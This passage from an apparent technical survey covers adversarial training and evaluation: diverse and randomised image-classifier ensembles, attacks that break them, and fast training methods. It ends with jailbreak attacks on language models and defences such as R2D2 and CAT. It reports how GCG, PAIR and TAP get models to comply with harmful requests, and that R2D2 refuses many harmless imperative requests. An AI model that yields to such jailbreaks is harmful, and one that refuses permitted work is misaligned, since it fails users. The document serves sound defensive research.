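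The method relies on the distinction between robust and non-robust features from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Robust features survive small perturbations. Non-robust features also predict the label well on clean images, but a small perturbation can erase or reverse them. Networks trained on the same data tend to learn similar non-robust features, so they share weaknesses.

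### How the training works

To find the weaknesses of a member f_j, the developer takes a source image x_s with label y_s and an unrelated target image x with label y, and solves

x′_j = argmin over z of ‖f_jˡ(z) − f_jˡ(x)‖², subject to ‖z − x_s‖∞ ≤ ε

where f_jˡ is the output of layer l of the member. Suppose the source shows a ship and the target a dog. The solution still looks like the ship to a person, but layer l responds to it almost as it does to the dog, so the member tends to answer "dog". Yang and colleagues call this step feature distillation. It is an adversarial attack aimed at an inner layer instead of the final answer, and they run it with ten steps of PGD with momentum.

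They measure the diversity of two members by the loss that each has on the other's distilled images with the target label y. If member j's image doesn't look like a dog to member i, that loss is high. Maximising it directly could make training diverge, because the loss has no upper limit. Yang and colleagues therefore train each member to give the source label instead:

min over f_i of E [ Σ L(f_i(x′_j), y_s) ], summed over all j ≠ i

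Member i has to classify images correctly as ships when the other members misclassify them as dogs. The loss contains no clean images because the distilled images are close enough to them.

The developer starts with networks already trained on clean images and picks a random layer for each epoch. For each batch, they distil images on every member's current weights, then update each member on the images from all the others. Each example is therefore coupled to the member it was distilled on and decoupled from the members that train on it. All the sources keep changing, unlike the fixed networks in ensemble adversarial training, so the developer can't compute the examples in advance. Training three ResNet-20s (small 20-layer networks) took 10.5 hours, compared with 11.5 hours for PGD training and one hour for ordinary training.

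### Different weaknesses instead of fewer

In ordinary adversarial training, a network trains on attacks against its own current weights, which pushes it towards robust features. Yang and colleagues point out that a DVERGE member can lower its loss more easily, by relying on non-robust features that the other members don't use. Those features help classify clean images, so the ensemble should lose little clean accuracy.

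The two linear members from the previous section, with weights (2, −1) and (−1, 2), are an extreme case because neither is vulnerable to the other's examples. Moving the weights further apart, to (5, −4) and (−4, 5), would lower each member's loss on the other's examples but make it more vulnerable to its own.

Real members came fairly close to this. In a three-member ensemble, 3% to 6% of the examples that fooled one member also fooled another, at a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), compared with 60% to 70% for an ADP ensemble. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, later found that three DVERGE members classified about 87% of one another's examples correctly but none of their own. When Yang and colleagues trained five members with a distillation budget of 0.07, the separation was weaker for at least one pair, with 79% of one member's examples fooling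 the other.

Ensemble members with different weaknesses can also hinder a white-box attacker, who needs a single perturbation that changes their averaged prediction. If M members have gradients of equal length at right angles to one another, the gradient of their average is shorter by a factor of √M, or about 2.8 for eight members. The attacker then needs a larger perturbation, but can still succeed if it fits within the attack budget.

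### Results on CIFAR-10

For the transfer test, Yang and colleagues made 30 adversarial versions of each image using ordinary ensembles, and counted the image as correct only if the target classified all 30 correctly. For the white-box test, they ran 50-step PGD from five random starts. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 images, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Members | Clean | Transfer, 0.01 | Transfer, 0.03 | Transfer, 0.05 | White-box, 0.01 | White-box, 0.02 | White-box, 0.03 |
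|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 94.4% | 9.7% | 0% | 0% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 3 | 91.3% | 83.2% | 51.0% | 15.8% | 37.4% | 10.2% | 2.2% |
| DVERGE | 5 | 91.9% | 83.8% | 55.0% | 21.4% | 47.7% | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| DVERGE | 8 | 91.1% | 85.2% | 65.0% | 34.9% | 56.5% | 26.3% | 10.7% |

With eight members and a perturbation budget of 0.01, DVERGE gained about 75 points against transfer attacks and about 54 against white-box attacks. At a budget of 0.03, it gained 65 points against transfer attacks but fewer than 11 against white-box attacks. Decoupled training therefore improved both kinds of robustness here, but the white-box gain shrank much more as the budget grew.

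The gain in robustness to transferred examples depended heavily on the attacker's surrogate models. When Yang and colleagues computed adversarial examples on other DVERGE ensembles, accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.03 fell from 65.0% to 32.0% for the eight-member ensemble and from 51.0% to 23.8% for the three-member ensemble. An attacker who knows the defence and can train a copy therefore removes about half of the benefit.

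Diversity may not explain the whole white-box gain either. Distilling from an early layer made the individual members somewhat more robust to attacks on their own weights, which Yang and colleagues hadn't expected. A three-member ensemble trained this way had 39.3% white-box accuracy at 0.01, compared with 33.5% for one distilled from the output layer, even though attacks transferred less between the second ensemble's members.

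### Adding coupled examples

Yang and colleagues then added adversarial training to each member's loss:

λ · (DVERGE loss) + max over δ of L(f_i(x_s + δ), y_s)

They set λ to 1 and computed the additional examples on each member. For comparison, they trained ensembles without the DVERGE loss, using PGD examples computed on the whole ensemble.

| Training | Members | Clean | Transfer, 0.01 | Transfer, 0.03 | White-box, 0.01 | White-box, 0.03 |
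|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 3 | 77.2% | 76.3% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 48.2% |
| PGD | 5 | 78.6% | 77.8% | 73.8% | 69.6% | 48.5% |
| PGD | 8 | 79.4% | 78.2% | 74.9% | 70.9% | 48.9% |
| DVERGE and PGD | 3 | 81.4% | 79.7% | 75.3% | 71.4% | 44.1% |
| DVERGE and PGD | 5 | 83.4% | 81.6% | 76.6% | 73.2% | 42.2% |
| DVERGE and PGD | 8 | 85.0% | 82.8% | 76.8% | 72.3% | 40.8% |

Adding PGD examples to the training of the eight-member DVERGE ensemble lowered its clean accuracy by 6.1 points. At a budget of 0.03, accuracy rose by 30.1 points under the white-box attack and by 11.8 points under transfer attacks. At a budget of 0.01, accuracy under transfer attacks fell by 2.4 points, so a developer who expects only weak transfer attacks would do better without the PGD examples.

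Compared with PGD training alone, the combination was 5.6 points more accurate on clean inputs and 1.9 points more accurate under the transfer attack at 0.03, but 8.1 points less accurate under the white-box attack. The transfer gain comes entirely from the higher clean accuracy, because the transfer attack lowered the combination's accuracy by 8.2 points and the PGD ensemble's by only 4.5. Such an ensemble did even worse against Sitawarin and colleagues' attacks from public models.

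Yang and colleagues attribute the drop in white-box robustness to limited capacity, since a network that learns more diverse non-robust features has less room for robust ones. Lowering λ to 0.5 with eight members raised robustness at large perturbation budgets and reduced clean accuracy, which supports their explanation. However, the methods compared also differ in whether the PGD examples come from the whole ensemble or from single members, so the DVERGE loss may not account for all of the drop.

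### A stronger attack on diverse ensembles

PGD is not a reliable test of such ensembles. In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) found that converting the members' scores to probabilities before averaging can leave very small gradients, and that members with different weaknesses can pull the attack in opposing directions. In their tests, fooling only three members could be enough to make an averaged ensemble of eight fail.

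Their attack, MORA, gives more influence to members whose answers are easiest to shift. When the ensemble averages probabilities, member m gets the weight

β_m = (1/M) · s_w · (1 + s_y − s_w)

where s_y is the member's probability for the correct class and s_w its probability for the leading wrong class. The weight drops to zero once the member favours the wrong class. A member with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 gets about 220 times the weight of one with 0.999 and 0.001, so the attack doesn't waste its budget on a member it can barely move. MORA combines the weighted scores with the ordinary ensemble loss.

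The table gives white-box accuracy for ensembles that average probabilities. GAL, like TRS, makes the members' gradients dissimilar. The last column uses the strongest version of MORA, which also targets each wrong class in turn.

| Ensemble | Budget | Members | PGD | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE | 0.01 | 3 | 44.49% | 30.58% | 25.26% |
| DVERGE | 0.01 | 5 | 54.61% | 43.29% | 39.50% |
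| DVERGE | 0.01 | 8 | 59.13% | 56.71% | 55.57% |
| ADP | 0.01 | 8 | 9.22% | 3.94% | 1.32% |
| GAL | 0.01 | 8 | 53.39% | 37.46% | 27.44% |
| TRS | 0.01 | 8 | 18.02% | 16.51% | 15.64% |
| DVERGE and PGD | 0.03 | 3 | 44.85% | 42.70% | 42.65% |
| DVERGE and PGD | 0.03 | 5 | 42.40% | 40.85% | 40.75% |
| DVERGE and PGD | 0.03 | 8 | 40.58% | 39.40% | 39.35% |

Even AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of the three-member DVERGE ensemble by five points and that of GAL by ten. Yu and colleagues report that most of the defences they tested had accuracy at or near 0% at a budget of 0.02.

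The eight-member DVERGE ensemble did well at 0.01. Yu and colleagues estimated that the defence's own evaluation overstated accuracy by 22, 16 and 4 points for three, five and eight members. But they started from higher accuracies than the averages Yang and colleagues published. Measured from those averages, the overestimates are about 12, 8 and 1 points, although the two tests may have used different training runs.

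The ensembles with adversarial training lost very little robustness under the stronger attack. Their white-box robustness comes largely from coupled examples, and PGD had measured it almost correctly. Yu and colleagues were surprised that larger ensembles of this kind were less robust. This may be because Yang and colleagues' loss gives each member two DVERGE terms in an ensemble of three and seven in an ensemble of eight, but only one PGD term in either case. Ensembles trained with PGD alone didn't get worse with size.

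An ensemble's robustness also depends on how it combines its members' outputs. Adding the members' raw scores instead of their probabilities raised the eight-member DVERGE ensemble's accuracy under MORA from 55.57% to 60.49%, without retraining. Majority voting lowered it to 46.10%. With raw scores, PGD overestimated the accuracy of the three DVERGE ensembles by less than two percentage points. Much of PGD's failure therefore came from converting the scores to probabilities.

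The earlier test for gradient masking would not have detected this. ADP fails the test because an eight-member ensemble had 4.9% accuracy under the white-box attack at a perturbation budget of 0.02 but only 0.4% under the transfer attack. DVERGE passes at every budget in Yang and colleagues' results because its transfer accuracy is so high that even a weak white-box attack reduces accuracy more than the transfer attack does.

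### Choosing a member at random

Running eight networks for every input takes a lot of computation. A randomised ensemble runs only one, picked at random for each input, and the attacker has to submit the image before knowing which. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) gave a theoretical argument for this approach in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*.

They treated attack and defence as a zero-sum game in which the attacker pays a small penalty for changing images. They proved that no fixed classifier and fixed attack can be best responses to each other. When the developer adapts the classifier to an attack, a different attack becomes better. They also proved that, if the attacker doesn't randomise, every fixed classifier has a higher worst-case risk than some random mixture of classifiers. The mixture in the proof combines the original classifier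 with the one that responds best to the optimal attack on the original.

Boosted Adversarial Training, a practical version of this approach, trains a first classifier with PGD, computes adversarial examples on it, and trains a second classifier on those examples in the ordinary way. The second classifier's training examples are all decoupled because none of them come from attacks on itself. At inference, the method uses the first classifier with 80% probability and the second with 20%.

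Pinot and colleagues reported that the mixture had 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD at a budget of 0.031, compared with 42% for a single PGD-trained classifier. Clean accuracy was 80% for the mixture and 83% for the single classifier. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack was 40% for the mixture and 26% for the single classifier. The attack averaged over both classifiers with their exact probabilities, a recommended precaution when testing randomised defences.

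Dbouk and Shanbhag traced the apparent gain to this averaging. The attack maximises the expected loss. For linear members, the gradient of that loss is a weighted sum of the members' weights, so each step is identical to a PGD step on an auxiliary classifier with blended weights, which need not belong to the ensemble.

The same two linear members show what can go wrong. Suppose each has a clean score of 0.2, the owner picks between them with equal probability, and the attacker may change each feature by 0.1. The table lists logistic losses.

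| Perturbation | Score of (2, −1) | Score of (−1, 2) | Expected loss | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.598 | 100% |
| Maximises the expected loss | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.644 | 100% |
| Computed on the first member | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.609 | 50% |

The perturbation with the highest expected loss causes no errors, while one with a lower loss fools the ensemble half the time. Running the attack for longer can't help, because it has already maximized the expected loss instead of the error rate. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests, a mixture of ResNet-20s had 62.95% accuracy under an attack with a random start and ten restarts, slightly more than the 61.10% under the plain attack.

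They proposed an attack called ARC, which works on one member at a time, starting with the one the owner uses most often. For each member, ARC moves the perturbation towards fooling that member and keeps the change only if the mixture's expected accuracy doesn't rise. They proved that when the members are linear and all classify the clean input correctly, ARC finds a harmful perturbation if one exists, though not always the most harmful one.

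They then trained their own mixtures with Pinot and colleagues' method. The budget was 8/255, except on ImageNet, where it was 4/255.

| Data set and network | PGD-trained classifier alone | Mixture, expected-loss attack | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
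| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

Every mixture was less robust than its first classifier alone. These mixtures used the first classifier with a probability of about 0.9, and 0.9 times 45.66% is 41.1%, so on ResNet-20 the second classifier contributed almost nothing under ARC. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probability, the mixture was always most robust when it never used the second classifier.

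DVERGE members did no better in this role. With three members and equal probabilities, accuracy at 8/255 was 43.36% under the expected-loss attack but 14.88% under ARC. A perturbation that fooled only one member would have left accuracy at about 58%, because the members were 87% accurate on one another's examples. ARC must therefore often have found perturbations that fooled all three.

These results don't contradict Pinot and colleagues' theorem, which assumes exact best responses, which ordinary training doesn't produce. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for randomised ensembles to help and proposes a boosting algorithm to train them.

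### White-box tests that attack another system

An attacker with full access to the weights can still optimise against something other than the deployed system. Pinot and colleagues' attack used both classifiers and their probabilities, but it in effect targeted a blend of the two rather than the mixture the owner would run. The resulting examples were decoupled from the mixture, so the white-box accuracy was too high. Transfer accuracy is usually too high for the same reason.

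*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes a similar error in the evaluation of a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image. The defence's developers optimised their strongest attack over a small set of fixed resizing and padding patterns, and reported 32.8% accuracy for an Inception v3. They had dismissed an attack over more patterns as computationally impossible. The paper reports that their attack had overfitted to the fixed patterns, and that optimising over the full distribution of random changes bypassed the defence. Averaging over the changes was the right remedy there because one network processed all the versions of the image, whereas averaging over a mixture of dissimilar classifiers can hide effective perturbations.

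MORA corrected an evaluation error distinct from decoupling. PGD on an averaged ensemble attacks the deployed function, but poor gradients keep it from finding the worst perturbation. More steps or a better loss can fix that, while fixing a decoupled evaluation requires changing the attack's objective.

For a randomised ensemble, a developer can catch the problem with a simple upper bound. Suppose the owner uses the first classifier with probability p, and its accuracy under a white-box attack on its own weights is r. An attacker can submit those same examples to the mixture, so even if the second classifier gets every one right, the mixture's accuracy is at most

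p · r + (1 − p)

This is about 51% for Dbouk and Shanbhag's ResNet-20 mixture, ten points below the 61.10% from the expected-loss attack. If the first classifier in Pinot and colleagues' CIFAR-10 mixture was as robust as their single PGD-trained classifier, the figure for that mixture is 53.6%, already below the 55% they reported.

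## Adversarial examples kept from earlier versions of the model

Separately trained networks can have very different weaknesses, but a single network changes little from one weight update to the next. A developer can therefore reuse perturbations computed on earlier weights and avoid much of the computation the attack requires. These examples are only slightly decoupled from the weights being trained on them, so they are a good test of Hwang and colleagues' conjecture that coupling is crucial to white-box robustness.

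### How long a perturbation stays harmful

In the linear example from the first section, the target had weights (3, −1, 2, 1), and the worst perturbation raised the second feature by 0.1 and lowered the others by 0.1. Suppose training moves the weights to (2.5, 0.2, 2, 1). The worst perturbation now lowers all four features and reduces the score by 0.57. The old perturbation still reduces it by 0.53, because the two perturbations differ only in the second feature, whose weight is close to zero. As weights change gradually, each one passes near zero before it changes sign, so an old perturbation loses its effect slowly.

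*Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result for deep networks. The researchers adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and saved the weights from the three epochs before the target version. They computed adversarial examples on the saved versions and compared the errors and losses these caused there and on the target. The ratios between saved and target versions were all above 0.93, higher than for networks trained in the same way from other random seeds.

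They also ran an attack that took only one PGD step per epoch, starting each time from the previous epoch's perturbation. After ten epochs on CIFAR-10, it caused as much loss as a 12-step attack that started from the clean image. On MNIST, 40 epochs of single steps matched a 35-step attack.

### Free adversarial training

To update the weights, a developer has to run a backward pass through the network, and the same pass can also supply the gradient for the image. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, used this to make adversarial training about as fast as ordinary training. Their method computes both gradients at the current weights θ and perturbation δ, then updates both:

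θ_new = θ − η ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y)

δ_new = clip(δ + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ, y)))

Clipping keeps the change to every pixel within the budget. The developer repeats the two updates m times on the same batch and divides the number of epochs by m, so the total number of weight updates stays the same. From the second repetition on, the model trains on a perturbation computed for its weights one update earlier. The first repetition uses perturbations left over from the previous batch, which were computed for other images.

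The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, 2 repetitions | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, 4 repetitions | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, 8 repetitions | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, 10 repetitions | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With eight repetitions, free training was one percentage point more robust than PGD training and took about a seventh of the time. A 100-step attack and an attack with ten restarts gave nearly the same results.

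On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 was less robust after free training than after training with two-step PGD, which took 3.5 times as long. With perturbations of up to 4/255, its accuracy under 100-step PGD was 31.8% after free training and 36.3% after two-step training. The larger ResNet-152 reached 36.0% with free training, which still took less time than two-step training of the ResNet-50.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) later compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, and free training again trailed PGD training. With a ResNet-18, free training reached 42.17% accuracy under AutoAttack, while PGD training with early stopping reached 48.68%. The gap was about as large under 20-step PGD (45.85% and 52.83%), so gradient masking is not a good explanation. The PGD baseline was much stronger than that of Shafahi and colleagues, although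 the networks also differed.

Free training took 215 minutes in this comparison, and PGD training took 265. Judging by the times for other methods, Jia and colleagues probably did not divide the number of epochs by the number of repetitions, which would explain why free training saved so little time.

### Storing perturbations between epochs

Zheng and colleagues' method, ATTA, stores a perturbation for every training image and improves it in the next epoch. ATTA-1 takes one attack step each time, and ATTA-10 takes ten. The last step always uses the current weights, so ATTA runs a coupled attack from an old starting point. The starting point matters a great deal in ATTA-1, though it would matter little with enough steps. On CIFAR-10, ATTA-1's step size is 0.015 and the budget is 0.031, so the current weights can change each pixel by only about half the budget, and older weights determine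 the rest.

Random crops and flips during training make it harder to reuse a perturbation, because the stored perturbation no longer lines up with the image. ATTA therefore records each transformation and reverses it before storing the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, it also discards all stored perturbations every ten epochs, because the weights change so much early in training that perturbations from that period soon become useless.

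| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 20-step PGD | 100-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 step | 93.18% | 22.30% | 21.63% | 435 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 87.49% | 47.07% | 46.77% | 2,027 |
| Free, 8 repetitions | 85.54% | 47.68% | 47.22% | 640 |
| ATTA-1 | 85.71% | 50.96% | 48.18% | 134 |
| ATTA-3 | 85.44% | 52.56% | 50.77% | 267 |
| ATTA-10 | 83.80% | 54.33% | 52.60% | 690 |

ATTA-1 was about 15 times as fast as ten-step PGD training, but only part of that speed-up comes from reusing perturbations. ATTA-10 takes as many attack steps per image as the PGD baseline and still finished in a third of the time, so the ATTA runs must have used a shorter training schedule. The shorter schedule accounts for roughly a factor of three, and ATTA-1's fewer attack steps account for the remaining factor of five.

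ATTA-1's advantage in accuracy is also uncertain. Its lead over PGD training shrank from 3.9 points under the 20-step attack to 1.4 under the 100-step attack, and Zheng and colleagues did not test it with AutoAttack, which appeared later. Their PGD baseline was also weak, since Pang and colleagues' ordinary PGD training did better with the same architecture, even under AutoAttack. Zheng and colleagues had a stronger baseline when they used the loss function of TRADES. Under 20-step PGD, ATTA-1 was then 2.1 points less robust than ten-step training, but it trained about ten times as fast. This comparison probably gives a better estimate of how much robustness is lost by using ATTA-1 to speed up training.

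When Zheng and colleagues reused ATTA-1's stored perturbations without reversing the crops and flips, accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 50.96% to 42.55%, while clean accuracy rose from 85.71% to 91.65%. The weights were equally old in both runs, so the difference measures the effect of a poor starting point, which a single small step could not correct. It does not directly measure the effect of the weights' age.

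### Single-step training from a stored start

Jia and colleagues used stored perturbations to prevent catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness in single-step training. They noticed that the adversarial training examples stopped fooling the network at about the time robustness collapsed, at epoch 20 with plain FGSM and epoch 74 with a random start. Two-step PGD did not have this problem. Its first step in effect gives the second step an adversarial starting point, so they looked for a way to get such a point without computing an additional gradient.

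They tried the perturbations from the previous batch, those from the same image in the previous epoch, and a running combination of the image's gradients from all earlier epochs. They also added a regulariser that penalises the difference between the network's predictions at the starting point and after the FGSM step. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for the best checkpoint of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

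| Starting point for FGSM | Without regulariser | With regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.07% | 46.80% |
| Previous batch | 43.30% | 47.47% |
| Previous epoch | 43.39% | 47.94% |
| All previous epochs | 43.99% | 49.00% |

The best version slightly outperformed PGD training (48.68%) and took 73 minutes, compared with 265 for PGD training. Most of the gain over random starts came from the regulariser, and stored perturbations added at most 2.2 points when it was used. Their benefit was clearer without the regulariser, when all three kinds of stored start kept at least 42% accuracy to the end of training, while the random start ended at 0%.

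Perturbations from the previous batch worked almost as well as perturbations from the same image, even though they belonged to unrelated images. This seems to conflict with ATTA's loss of eight points when its perturbations were misaligned. The size of the attack step may explain the difference. ATTA-1 needs more than four steps to move a pixel from one end of the budget to the other, while an attack with a step as large as the budget needs two. If Jia and colleagues used a step close to the full budget, it would have overwritten much more of the old perturbation than ATTA-1's step does.

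Reusing perturbations from the previous batch also avoids storing one for every image, which took too much memory on ImageNet. At a budget of 4/255, this version had 34.9% accuracy on ImageNet under 50-step PGD, compared with 33.1% for free training, and took half the time. At 8/255, its accuracy was 14.3%, while the accuracy of training with random starts fell to zero.

Both approaches are still in use. Awad and colleagues used free training for the robust ImageNet models in their 2025 transfer study. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) and *SORA* (2026) discuss initialization from earlier perturbations among current methods for fast adversarial training.

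### Examples that the developer never updates

At the other extreme, a developer can compute the adversarial examples once and train on them throughout. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) compares this with ordinary PGD training for logistic regression. The fixed training set contained the clean data and ten PGD copies of it, computed on a frozen, ordinarily trained model. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) under attacks on the final model.

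| Attack budget | Fixed examples | Examples from current weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.56% | 74.02% |
| 0.1 | 54.98% | 73.28% |
| 0.2 | 40.38% | 72.54% |

The gap at a budget of 0.2 is 32 points. Ten copies probably added little variety, because a linear model's gradient has the same direction at every point, so PGD pushes all copies of an input the same way. The results for fixed examples are averages reported without the variation between runs, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

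Training on fixed examples can give deep networks some white-box robustness, though far less than PGD training does, as in Wang and Yu's CIFAR-10 comparison. *Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (2022) reports a similar partial gain from ordinary training on a fixed set. In one group of four tests, a network trained on clean images had at most 9.85% robust accuracy, while networks trained on adversarial examples made against an ordinary classifier had 17.86% to 48.21%.

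Using a robust classifier to compute the fixed examples made the results worse, with robust accuracy between 0.21% and 11.68% in the same four tests. A linear classifier with two features shows how this can happen. Suppose the robust classifier has weights (1, 0) because the second feature, though useful on clean data, is easy to perturb. An attack on this classifier changes only the first feature. The second feature stays intact in the resulting examples, so a new model trained on them can learn to rely on it, and an attacker can then perturb it. PGD training would prevent this, because the attack would change the second feature as soon as the model gave it any weight.

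Unlike the examples in free training and ATTA, fixed examples come from a different model, which may be far from the one that trains on them, and the developer never adjusts the examples to the current weights. None of these studies varies only the age of the source weights, so the claim that fixed examples fail because the weights have moved too far is an inference. To test it, a developer could recompute the examples on the network's own weights every 1, 100 or 10,000 updates and compare the final white-box accuracies. Zheng and colleagues measured high transfer only over three epochs and give no results for reset periods other than ten epochs on CIFAR-10.

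### Whether robustness can come from the data alone

A fixed data set might do better if its designer optimised it for robustness instead of just attacking one model. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, tried this with kernel regression, which predicts labels from an input's similarity to the training examples. They chose a similarity measure that approximates very wide neural networks. A formula gives the fitted model directly, so they could calculate how changing a training image would affect the model's errors under attack. In each round they attacked the fitted model with PGD and altered the training images and labels to reduce the resulting loss. They then froze the data set and trained ordinary networks on it, without computing adversarial examples on those networks.

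The table compares these networks with adversarially trained ones on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Optimised data, clean | Optimised data, 20-step PGD | Optimised data, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 72.10% | 67.03% | 0.00% | 26.18% |
| AlexNet | 68.87% | 49.06% | 0.89% | 18.95% |
| VGG11 | 74.88% | 53.18% | 0.27% | 24.09% |
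| ResNet-20 | 81.53% | 0.20% | 0.00% | 35.35% |

Under PGD, the small network looked more than twice as robust as its adversarially trained counterpart, which had 31.49% accuracy. Under AutoAttack, the small network had no robustness, and even at half the budget its accuracy was only 0.02%.

Tsilivis and colleagues attribute the PGD result to overconfidence. The networks classified almost all test images with extremely high confidence, and for correctly classified images both the loss and its gradient shrank towards zero. This is also gradient masking, but it came from the training data alone, since training used no single-step attack and the networks had no unusual components.

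Tsilivis and colleagues found the same problem in a well-known earlier data set. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* had reported that ordinary training could produce some robustness if the images contained only the features used by a robust network. Its creators built the data set by adjusting random images until they produced the same activations in the robust network's inner layer as the original images. The small network trained on Tsilivis and colleagues' own version of the data set had 52.91% accuracy under PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

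These failures show that PGD alone is a poor test of robustness obtained from fixed data, but not that every fixed set leads to gradient masking, since neither data set consists of ordinary adversarial examples. An attacker could also break these networks without access to their weights. Square, a query attack included in AutoAttack, reduced the small network's accuracy to 0.03% when trained on the optimised data and to 0.01% when trained on the robust-feature data.

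## Language models trained on fixed or freshly optimised attacks

Training on fixed adversarial examples gave image classifiers little white-box robustness, but developers of language models have a stronger reason to use them. Optimising an attack on a language model takes far longer than running PGD on an image, so computing fresh attacks at every training step is often impractical.

### What changes when the input is text

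A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker has to search among replacement tokens because it can't shift a token slightly in the direction of the gradient. GCG, a standard white-box attack, searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply with a harmful request. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that finding one such prompt for a model with seven billion parameters takes 20 minutes on an A100 GPU.

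Attacks on language models also have no perturbation budget. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the attacker may submit any text, so adversarial training has to restrict what the model outputs, whereas for images it makes the model less sensitive to small changes. They define an attack's success rate as the share of its prompts for which a separate classifier finds the requested harmful behaviour in the model's answer.

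When white-box and black-box attacks don't share a perturbation budget, full white-box robustness no longer guarantees black-box robustness. A language model might withstand every string GCG can append to a request and still comply when someone rewords the request, because training didn't cover that rewording.

Most of this literature contrasts "static" with "dynamic" training, so applying the terms coupled and decoupled to it is an interpretation. On this reading, a fixed collection of attack prompts is decoupled, and prompts or perturbations optimised against the current weights are coupled. A pool of prompts that the developer occasionally refreshes falls in between. *HarmBench* mentions two experiments that preceded or accompanied its own method. One trained on a static set of harmful prompts, with negative results, and the other generated new prompts four times during training.

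### R2D2 and its pool of prompts

Mazeika and colleagues proposed R2D2, which keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each training step it draws eight, improves them with five steps of GCG on the current weights, and trains the model to refuse them. Every 50 steps it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. Each prompt is drawn about once every 22 steps, so the attack starts from a prompt optimised against slightly older weights and then optimises it against the current ones. ATTA did the same with stored image perturbations.

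They compared the resulting model with Zephyr 7B, an undefended model built from the same base. PAIR and TAP are query attacks in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's answers.

| Attack | What the attacker optimised against | Success on Zephyr 7B | Success on R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | The target's weights | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| GCG, transferred | Other models | 61.1% | 0.0% |
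| PAIR | The target's answers | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | The target's answers | 66.5% | 60.8% |
| TAP, transferred | Another model | 69.3% | 54.3% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Nothing (fixed prompts) | 66.0% | 13.6% |

Attacks optimised against R2D2 itself succeeded only about six percentage points more often than transferred attacks, whereas switching from GCG to TAP raised the success rate by 55 points. R2D2 had learned to resist the kind of attack it trained on, and this affected the success rate far more than which model's weights or answers the attacker used. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training may need several different attacks.

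On MT-Bench, a test of general knowledge and conversation, R2D2 scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for a similar undefended model. This gap understates the loss of usefulness. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, wrote 40 harmless requests in the imperative style of the harmful training prompts, and R2D2 answered only 42.5%. It refused to tell a story when ordered to, but told one when asked politely. It also complied with some harmful requests when they were phrased politely, so it had partly learned to refuse requests because of their style.

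### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search over tokens. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and these numbers can change by small amounts just as pixels can. Their method, CAT, adds a perturbation of limited Euclidean length to every embedding in a harmful prompt and uses ten gradient steps on the current weights to make a harmful answer more likely. It then minimises

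−log f(y | x + δ) + log f(ŷ | x + δ) − log f(y_u | x_u)

where f is the probability that the model gives to an answer, y is a refusal, ŷ is the harmful answer, and x_u and y_u are an ordinary request and its answer. The first two terms make refusal more likely and compliance less likely under attack. The third preserves usefulness. A variant called CAPO drops the third term and instead keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

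These examples are fully coupled, and each takes 20 passes through the network, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that this reduces computation over a whole training run by a factor of at least 299. They assume that R2D2 uses 2,000 steps with 32 attack prompts each, but *HarmBench* describes 500 steps with eight each, so the real factor may be much smaller.

Perturbed embeddings usually don't correspond to any text, so it was unclear whether resisting them would protect a model against real prompts. The table gives attack success rates on 40 harmful requests. The polite rewordings are the same for every model, while GCG and PAIR optimise new prompts against the model being tested.

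| Model | Training | Polite rewording | GCG | PAIR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 42.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 6.74 |
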